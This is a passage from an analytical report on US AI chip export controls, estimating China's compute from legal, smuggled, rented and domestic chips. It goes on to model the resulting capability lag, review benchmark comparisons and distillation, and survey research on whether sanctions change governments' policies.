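ChinaTalk's figure is lower, 452,000 with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two groups disagree more about how powerful the chips were than about how many there were (378,000 against Epoch AI's 466,000). Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s. A single new case can also change these estimates. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000, after news of the Supermicro case.

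Trade records offer a partial check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this kind of mismatch, because exporters have a reason to hide restricted chips, while importers have little reason to, since selling the chips is legal inside China. At the ratio of price to compute in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate, through a single country. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since countries often record goods in transit differently.

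C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, documented much smaller amounts. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million over about six months, and that 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years. It also examined Megaspeed, whose imports came to $4.6 billion. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth about $13 million in June 2026, nearly as much as C4ADS found in all 50 shipments. If the allegations hold up, most smuggled compute has moved through a few corporate schemes worth billions of dollars, and catching one of those stops far more compute than catching many small shipments.

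Smuggling hasn't met Chinese demand. CNA's source said that at the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers cost over 20 million yuan.

### Rented chips

In its April count, ChinaTalk estimated rented capacity at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That made renting the largest of the four sources, at more than a third of the total. Zakaria listed the foreign clusters that serve Chinese companies, the biggest being a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia, and estimated a range for each from tender documents and press reports. He then applied a guessed multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese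 firms, and none would say.

ChinaTalk doubted at the time that Chinese developers could use this capacity for large training runs, because of delays in sending data between China and the sites. A reader objected that the delays hardly matter and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about the delays, since chips mostly exchange data within the site during training.

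By November ChinaTalk had changed its view and estimated that rented clusters, at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, supply a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models. It also cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips for six leading models. Those laboratories can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them.

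In its November article, ChinaTalk also lowered its estimate of the rented share of China's *total* compute to about a fifth. The rented amount had, if anything, grown since April, so ChinaTalk must have raised its estimate of compute from other sources.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expected rented computing power to grow faster than the rest of China's supply. It forecast that rented capacity would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, while China's total would rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian trade site ServerNews. Renting would then supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute and smuggling another 7 percent, according to NDTV Profit.

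IFP made that forecast before the November rule, which requires licences for most of this business. If the bureau enforces the rule strictly, its figure of 2.8 million is far too high. But Chinese companies can still rent from data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk thinks Huang's return makes strict enforcement less certain.

### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimated the total for Chinese-made chips at about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei's Ascend chips made up more than three-quarters of the total. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, came next with about 70,000. Sales are fairly well known from company reports, but it's unclear how close the chips come to their advertised speed. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek train a model on Ascends, but that DeepSeek still couldn't complete the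 run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Many of these chips are only partly Chinese. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and sorts them by where the memory comes from:

| Ascend model | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
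| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents in total. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimate in the case most favourable to Huawei is 6 percent.

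Huawei's main problem in 2026 is memory. It has access to enough processor silicon, most of which now comes from SMIC, China's leading foundry. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 of those monthly wafers.

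HBM is much scarcer. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. That year, Chinese firms relied on smuggled components and a stockpile of more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, bought before the December 2024 control took effect. The stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

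After that, Huawei will depend on CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC, plus whatever it can smuggle. Epoch AI calculates how far behind Nvidia this would leave it by multiplying two ratios. One is how much more usable HBM Nvidia has, and the other is how much more compute Nvidia gets from each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times Huawei's output

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times Huawei's output

The memory gap should shrink quickly, since SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to be starting 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028. But Nvidia's chips should improve faster than Huawei's over the same period, because TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors in a given area as SMIC. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

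Epoch AI also tried assumptions more favorable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, a trade worth over $40 billion, it would reach 11 percent. Under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. However, ServerNews reports that Huawei has brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

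### Adding up the four sources

| Source | ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 90% range | Other 2026 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | H200s have since added perhaps under 100,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk, November: about 1.2 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Epoch AI: Huawei adds 880,000 during 2026 |
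| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | IFP: 4.6 million |

ChinaTalk's range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, that range is too wide, because the estimates are unlikely to all be far too low or all be far too high.

IFP's 4.6 million can be reconciled with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. ChinaTalk mostly counted chips that had reached users by early 2026, and Huawei's output during the year accounts for about half the difference. The smuggling estimates are harder to reconcile. IFP's smuggled share, 7% of 8.8 million, is about 620,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, which is less than Epoch AI thinks had arrived by the end of 2025. Either IFP started from a much lower figure or it expected smuggling nearly to stop.

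Some of the published shares also measure different things. Epoch AI says smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, but that leaves out rented chips. ChinaTalk includes them, and its figures put the smuggled share at 16 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. These shares are based on where the chips are, regardless of who uses them. The estimate for China is close to ChinaTalk's count without rented capacity, which is 1.8 million out of roughly 20 million worldwide, or 9 percent.

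These groups borrow from each other, so their agreement offers only limited reassurance. ChinaTalk took its legal imports and Huawei figures from Epoch AI, and both based their smuggling models on one by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. An official Chinese figure would be a better check. A commenter on ChinaTalk's article cited one from a government speech, which put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations per second) at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

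The worldwide total of 20 million is also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that Nvidia alone will add 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. China's compute grew by perhaps 60 percent during the year, but the world's more than doubled, so China's share, including rented chips, has probably dropped from about 14 percent to 10 or 11 percent.

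### Did the controls build up China's chip industry?

Critics of the controls, including Huang, argue that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers. Some of the evidence fits this view. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of compute, measured by rated speed, after Washington tightened the rules on the H20. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, observes in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips seemed to roll out faster as the controls tightened, and that developers were adapting more models to those chips.

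Epoch AI describes how a shortage of Nvidia chips could start a self-reinforcing process in which laboratories tune their models for Huawei's chips, run into faults, and so help Huawei fix its software. Investors seem to expect something similar. The day after the November rule came out, SMIC's shares rose by as much as 9 percent, while those of the model developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent, according to NDTV Profit.

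IFP replies that controls on chipmaking tools keep Huawei from producing enough chips to meet demand, so American sales wouldn't take much business from it. IFP also argues that Beijing would steer buyers towards Chinese chips anyway. China's earlier policies support this view of Beijing's intentions. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later, well before Washington cut off Huawei in 2019 or restricted AI chips in 2022.

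Beijing's treatment of the H200 also supports IFP. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026, and Beijing left them there while Chinese companies were paying triple the old price on the grey market. But critics of the controls can reply that the controls are why Beijing is wary of relying on American chips. Washington had let Nvidia sell the H20 and then stopped the sales in April 2025, and it could do the same with the H200. The refusal shows how much Beijing was willing to give up for self-sufficiency in 2026, but not whether it would have given up as much without the controls.

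The argument also depends on the type of control. Controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's Ascends, while controls on HBM and chipmaking tools restrict how many Huawei can make. As long as memory is the bottleneck, extra demand can't raise Huawei's output much this year. It can raise Huawei's profits and give CXMT a reason to expand, so if the controls did strengthen the industry, most of the extra output would come towards 2030.

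Better evidence would separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese policy. One test is to compare AI chips with older kinds of chip, which American rules mostly leave alone. If Chinese production of both grew at similar rates, state policy is the more likely cause. Another is to check whether SMIC and CXMT decided to expand before or after each round of controls. Orders from private companies such as ByteDance would also help, because these companies prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, which might have provided a clean test, but Beijing then restricted imports, so nobody could see whether buyers would have gone back to it.

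Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong takes a position between the two sides, and it fits the evidence so far better than either argument alone. He said in a syndicated report carried by NDTV Profit that China means to wean itself off the United States within two or three years, and that the timeline "has accelerated but hasn't changed". The November rule will test his view again. If Chinese laboratories lose their rented chips after February 2027 and CXMT then builds more HBM lines than it had already planned, that would be fairly direct evidence that the controls speed up substitution.

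## How a shortage of chips affects AI capability

A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power tends to have models about as good as its rival's were some months earlier, rather than a tenth as good, because computing power keeps growing and methods keep improving on both sides. This delay is called the capability lag.

### From fewer chips to later models

In the simplest version of the argument, two numbers determine the lag. One is the deficit, the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The other is the yearly growth in *effective compute*, which is the physical computation that goes into training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If both sides grow at the same rate, the follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has multiplied by the deficit. Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

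lag = ln(deficit) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Suppose the deficit is tenfold and training compute grows fivefold a year, while methods stay the same:

ln 10 ÷ ln 5 = 2.30 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months

Now suppose that better algorithms also make each unit of compute three times as productive every year, and that both sides learn of them at the same time. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year:

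ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 2.30 ÷ 2.71 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months

A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips can match what the leader does today sooner than its chip supply alone would suggest, because next year it will need only a third as much hardware to do so.

The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute deficit, which makes it hard to gain a long lead through export controls. At 15-fold annual growth, each doubling of the deficit adds about three months, whether it goes from 5-fold to 10-fold or from 50-fold to 100-fold. A government that halves its rival's compute gains about three months, and has to halve it again to gain three more. Faster progress also shortens the lag in months, even if the leader still trains its models with ten times as much compute.

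A tenfold deficit is a reasonable middle figure for the United States and China. Epoch AI's customs estimates imply a gap of about seven to one, which gives a lag of nearly nine months. But large training runs usually need many chips in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That is a deficit of about 14-fold, which gives a lag of a year.

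The formula also assumes the deficit stays constant. If American training compute grew fivefold a year and Chinese compute threefold, a tenfold deficit today would mean a lag of about 13 months, and a year later the lag would be about 15 months.

### What the tests find

To measure the lag, testers take a new Chinese model, find the earliest American model that performed equally well, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

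The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar result for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, and put the lag at about eight months. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as if the models were students taking an exam. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

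On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests were private, so developers couldn't have tuned their models to them. On one public test of competition mathematics, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78. CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, but it committed to its tests in advance, and Epoch AI's average is close to CAISI's figure.

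The choice of test also helps explain reports that the gap has almost disappeared. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent (Caixin Global, 2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent by comparing the best Chinese and American scores on the LiveBench test, 81.1 and 83.4 (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). V4 Pro was also three points behind in mathematics but 34 points behind on PortBench. A percentage gap on one test can't be converted into a number of months behind.

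The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested its hacking skills. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model on 70 short tasks, and one almost seven months old on longer attacks against simulated networks. The institute is less confident in the second result because the test used few networks.

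| Tester | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |

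Epoch AI's four-month figure compares open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. China's best models are mostly open and America's are mostly closed, so comparing open with closed models often means comparing Chinese with American ones. However, Alibaba's Qwen 4 is Chinese and closed, while Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines Lab, is American and open, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If an American company released the best open model, the lag between open and closed models would shrink without bringing China any closer to the lead.

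The four-month lag may also understate how far behind the open models were. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 index points. It also finds that the leading score rises by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. Both estimates of the lag can be right if closed models had just improved unusually fast. An open model might then match a closed one from four months earlier, but the newest closed model would be much further ahead.

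Rankings also change with each release. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index that month but had fallen to ninth by September. By late November, the best American model scored 65 points on that index and the best Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware, though Artificial Analysis had changed its tests by then.

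Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

### Why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts

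Most of these measurements put the lag at four to eight months, while the formula gives nine to 12 months for the likely deficits. One reason for the difference may be that Chinese companies use a larger share of their best chips for training. Suppose an American developer uses a tenth of its compute for its largest training run, and a Chinese developer with a tenth as much total compute uses three-tenths of its own. The American run then uses about 3.3 times as much compute as the Chinese one, instead of ten times as much, and the predicted lag falls to about five months.

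Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that many Chinese teams save their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to run finished models. They also note that dozens of companies compete for China's supply, which makes it harder for any one of them to assemble enough chips for a very large training run.

Chinese researchers also seem to have put more effort into using computing power efficiently. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them without retraining every weight. They also counted how often developers copied AI software projects to modify them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143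 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The timing suggests a response to American policy, but the study can't rule out that the increase simply reflected rapid growth in Chinese AI.

Efficiency gains that also spread to American developers don't reduce the deficit. They shorten the lag only by speeding up growth for everyone, so the formula already includes them. Chinese developers catch up further through methods that they keep to themselves or that work especially well on weaker hardware.

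Open publication spreads methods in both directions. The 10-month estimate assumes that China learns of new algorithms immediately. If American laboratories kept a year's worth of improvements secret, China's effective compute deficit would grow from tenfold to thirtyfold, and the lag from about 10 months to 15. Open weights also let one Chinese company build on another's finished model instead of repeating the work. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the originals of the same size.

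Another shortcut is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. The weaker developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger one's computing without paying for it. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The FBI and two other US agencies made a similar accusation that month, according to The Korea Times. Moonshot credits the performance of its Kimi K3 model to changes in its architecture.

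Distillation works only while the stronger model is available to copy, and it may not transfer every skill equally well. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. One possible reason is that American developers block many hacking requests, which leaves few good examples to copy.

The measured lag may also understate the real one. Testers can count only from a model's release date, and American laboratories may use a model internally for months before releasing it. If Chinese companies release theirs sooner after training, comparing release dates makes the gap look smaller than it is.

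### Running models for many users

A shortage of chips limits how many people can use a model more directly than it limits the model's quality. A developer with a tenth of the chips can train a model to today's standard in about 10 months. But if two companies run the same model, the one with a tenth of the other's chips can produce only a tenth as many answers at a time.

Running a popular model can soon take more compute than training it did. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, while running the model takes two operations per weight for every token it writes. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens has therefore used as much compute again once it has written 90 trillion. If 100 million people each ask for 10,000 tokens a day, that takes 90 days:

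90 trillion ÷ (100 million × 10,000) = 90

Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thinks the chip controls may have hurt China's deployment of AI. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), he notes that DeepSeek restricted outside developers' access to its R1 model after releasing it in January 2025, presumably because it couldn't meet demand. He adds that Huawei has built almost no AI data centres abroad. The one deal he found, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, fell through when the Malaysian government withdrew its announcement.

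But Miller also cites press reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle. He attributes much of this to state-owned companies that ran their data centres badly, and says the controls may have encouraged some of them to buy chips for political reasons. A country can have both idle chips and a shortage if the idle chips sit in small, unreliable data centres that DeepSeek can't use.

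Chinese developers have also made their models cheap to run. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Because most leading Chinese models are open, a company in Europe or India can run them on its own Nvidia chips. The chip shortage in China doesn't limit that use, but it does limit what the developers can earn by running their models themselves. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A price war in China has also contributed to this gap by keeping prices low.

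A shortage of chips for running models can also slow training. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt many tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed, and each attempt requires running the model. Developers also need chips to test new methods. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, expects compute to be decisive because it limits training, experiments and deployment.

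### Military uses

Many military uses of AI need little compute. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small model on a battery-powered processor that it carries. Software that sorts satellite photographs or predicts engine failures does a narrow task, so engineers can train it on far fewer chips than a general chatbot needs. If the Chinese armed forces took 10,000 H100-equivalents for such work, they would use about half a percent of even the lowest estimate of China's total AI compute.

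Hacking requires a more capable model, but once somebody has trained one, a single operation is cheap. UK AISI had models attack a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt cost about $85 with an American model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get very far, but Kimi K3 later completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a real target would usually be harder.

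Compute matters more for very large military tasks, such as searching a whole country's communications or running thousands of hacking attempts at once. Armed forces that want the best general-purpose model are also as far behind as commercial developers. But they often take years to adopt a new system, so an eight-month delay in getting a model may not be what holds them up.

The controls probably do less to limit Chinese military AI than official statements about weapons suggest. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, proposes a narrower policy in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025). It would keep advanced AI from the Chinese military while letting American companies sell to other Chinese buyers. But an army that needs only a few thousand chips could get them through a civilian company under that policy, or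 from smugglers under the present one.

### What Chinese developers report

Chinese developers have complained about limited access to chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," as quoted by AI Frontiers. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested in 2025 that shortages could slow the adoption of AI by raising costs or limiting how many people could use it.

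More detailed accounts came out after the November 2026 rule on rented chips, all from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips, mostly overseas. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, and says Chinese capacity couldn't make up the difference. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. The company has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their chips.

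Z.ai had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One of the sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation, and thought the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. The safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun copying from Google's and Meta's models instead. American companies tightened their safeguards and Washington closed off access to rented chips within a few months of each other, so if the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rule contributed.

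These companies have reasons to exaggerate the shortage, because it can excuse a late product and help them argue for government help. Their actions are better evidence than their statements. DeepSeek gave up revenue when it turned customers away, and the high prices on China's grey market show that buyers want more chips than they can get.

### Miller and the sceptics

Miller said in July 2025 that the controls had "not really" held back the quality of Chinese models, but he thought they had worked much better against Chinese chipmaking. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, kept ASML from delivering its most advanced lithography machine to SMIC. Miller believes that without that decision, SMIC might now be second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. He also said the gap between American and Chinese models might widen over the following year or two as American companies built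 much larger data centres.

ITIF agrees with him about the machines and supports restricting them, arguing that "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." It disagrees with him about the chips, and calls the Biden administration's controls on them largely a failure because they gave Chinese buyers a reason to support Huawei. In May 2025 it cited analysts who expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. That forecast looks too optimistic, since DeepSeek's tests found that the 910C reached about 60 percent of the H100's performance, according to Blablová and Rahman.

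Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that strict controls made sense only if more compute would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. It claimed that progress had levelled off by February 2026, so the United States was giving up a large market for little benefit. Later results contradict the claim about progress. UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability two months later, and Epoch AI finds steady growth in its index since September 2024.

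Brookings is more convincing when it observes that Chinese companies built very good models despite the controls. It cites Z.ai's GLM-5, which it describes as relying entirely on Chinese chips. Yet a rule on rented American chips could now delay Z.ai's next flagship model, so the company still seems to depend on them.

None of the three sources estimates how much of China's lag the controls caused. Chinese AI companies earn less than American ones, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. The formula gives a rough idea of the controls' effect. If China would have had a third of America's compute without them, instead of about a seventh, the controls account for nearly four months of its almost nine-month lag. If it would have had a fifth, they account for about six weeks.

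## Whether economic pressure changes what governments do

Even a delay of a few months hurts China, and the government imposing the controls can use that harm as leverage. If chip controls hurt enough, Beijing might give up a weapons programme or accept limits on its AI to have the controls lifted. Political scientists have debated for decades how often economic pressure wins such concessions. Most of their evidence comes from sanctions, so it applies to chip controls only as far as the two are alike.

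### When a government gives in

Researchers call the government that applies the pressure the sender and the government under pressure the target. If the target refuses, it suffers whatever harm the restriction does. If it yields, it loses the disputed policy and also some standing, because other governments and its own citizens see that it backed down. It must also believe that its answer will make a difference. It gives in when

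cost of the restriction × (chance of suffering it after refusing − chance of suffering it after yielding) > value of the policy + cost of being seen to yield

Suppose a government values a missile programme at $6 billion and thinks that being seen to yield would cost it another $2 billion. A foreign embargo would cost it $12 billion.

| What the target believes | Expected saving from yielding | Cost of yielding | Decision |
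|---|---|---|---|
| The embargo will come if it refuses, and only then | 12 × (1 − 0) = $12 billion | $8 billion | Yields |
| The sender may be bluffing, so the chance after refusing is 50% | 12 × (0.5 − 0) = $6 billion | $8 billion | Refuses |
| The embargo will come if it refuses, and has a 40% chance of coming anyway | 12 × (1 − 0.4) = $7.2 billion | $8 billion | Refuses |

The embargo would do the same harm in all three cases, but it changes the target's policy only if the target believes both the threat and the promise.

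Rivals are especially hard to pressure into concessions. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) found that governments concede less when they expect frequent conflict with the country applying the pressure, because they worry that a concession today will weaken them in the next dispute. If that worry raised the cost of being seen to yield from $2 billion to $7 billion, the government in the example would refuse even in the first case, because yielding would cost it $13 billion. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* also reports that sanctions tend to work better against allies than against adversaries.

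### One success in three, or one in 23

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott produced the best-known estimate of how often sanctions succeed. The 1990 edition of their study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, covered 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, or about a third. They gave each case one score out of four for how far the side imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and another for how much the sanctions contributed. A case was a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more, so a "somewhat successful" result to which sanctions made a "modest contribution" counted.

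*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes and found that only five met a stricter test. The target had to concede a significant part of what the sender demanded, the concession had to come after the sanctions or the threat of them, and no other explanation for the concession could be more credible.

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
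|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| Trade dispute, not a sanction | 6 |
| Impossible to tell | 3 |
| Success | 5 |

The 18 cases include military defeats, threats of superior force and coups with foreign backing. In one case, Greece in 1925, the League of Nations rejected economic sanctions and sent warships instead.

Pape's rate of 5 in 115 is slightly too low, because the 115 include cases that he thought proved nothing about sanctions. Without the 27 that he attributed to force, called trade disputes or couldn't classify, the rate is 5 in 88, or about 6 percent. He also looked for mistakes only among the claimed successes, so his review could only lower the total. But he would have had to miss about 24 successes among the remaining cases for the rate to return to a third.

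The economic losses in the original study also support Pape's doubts. In 21 of the 40 claimed successes, the target lost less than 1 percent of its national income. A loss that small could change a policy the target hardly valued, but it is unlikely to have brought down a government or stopped a war by itself. Pape adds that nationalism makes people willing to bear hardship, that modern states find substitutes for what they can't import, and that rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents.

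Elliott (1998), in *The Sanctions Glass*, replied that she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions helped to bring about an outcome, not whether they were enough to cause it. Pape stood by his conclusion in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The two were partly answering different questions. White rule in Rhodesia, for example, ended in 1979, after 14 years of sanctions and a growing guerrilla war. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted this as a success because they thought the sanctions had contributed. Pape credited the guerrillas, since the sanctions had done little in their first ten years. Pape's question, whether sanctions are enough on their own, is more useful for judging chip controls, because Washington isn't fighting a war against China that the controls could assist.

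Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) later expanded the study to 174 cases, but a larger sample can't settle the disagreement while researchers define success differently.

### Compared with what?

Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, objects that a success rate can't by itself tell a government whether to use sanctions. It also needs to know what they cost, and what its other options would cost and achieve. Suppose a change in a rival's policy is worth 100 to the sender. Sanctions have a 5 percent chance of achieving it and cost 2, while a war has a 50 percent chance and costs 60:

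sanctions: 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3

war: 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10

The sanctions will almost certainly fail, but they are still a better choice than war. Baldwin cites estimates that governments that start wars win 40 to 72 percent of the time, but those estimates leave out what the wars cost.

Baldwin also gives sanctions credit for imposing costs on a target that refuses to give in. He borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which an enemy buys a bullet and you buy a bulletproof vest. If the vest was expensive, the enemy spent his money well, even though he never hurt you. Pape had objected to an earlier version of this idea because sanctions can't fail if imposing any cost counts as success. His objection is weaker against Baldwin's later version, which also counts the cost to the sender, so that sanctions fail if they cost the sender more than they cost the target.

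It is reasonable to defend chip controls as denial, since China has to spend money and time replacing American chips. But a government that spends money to protect itself from the controls hasn't changed its policy.

### Threats that never become sanctions

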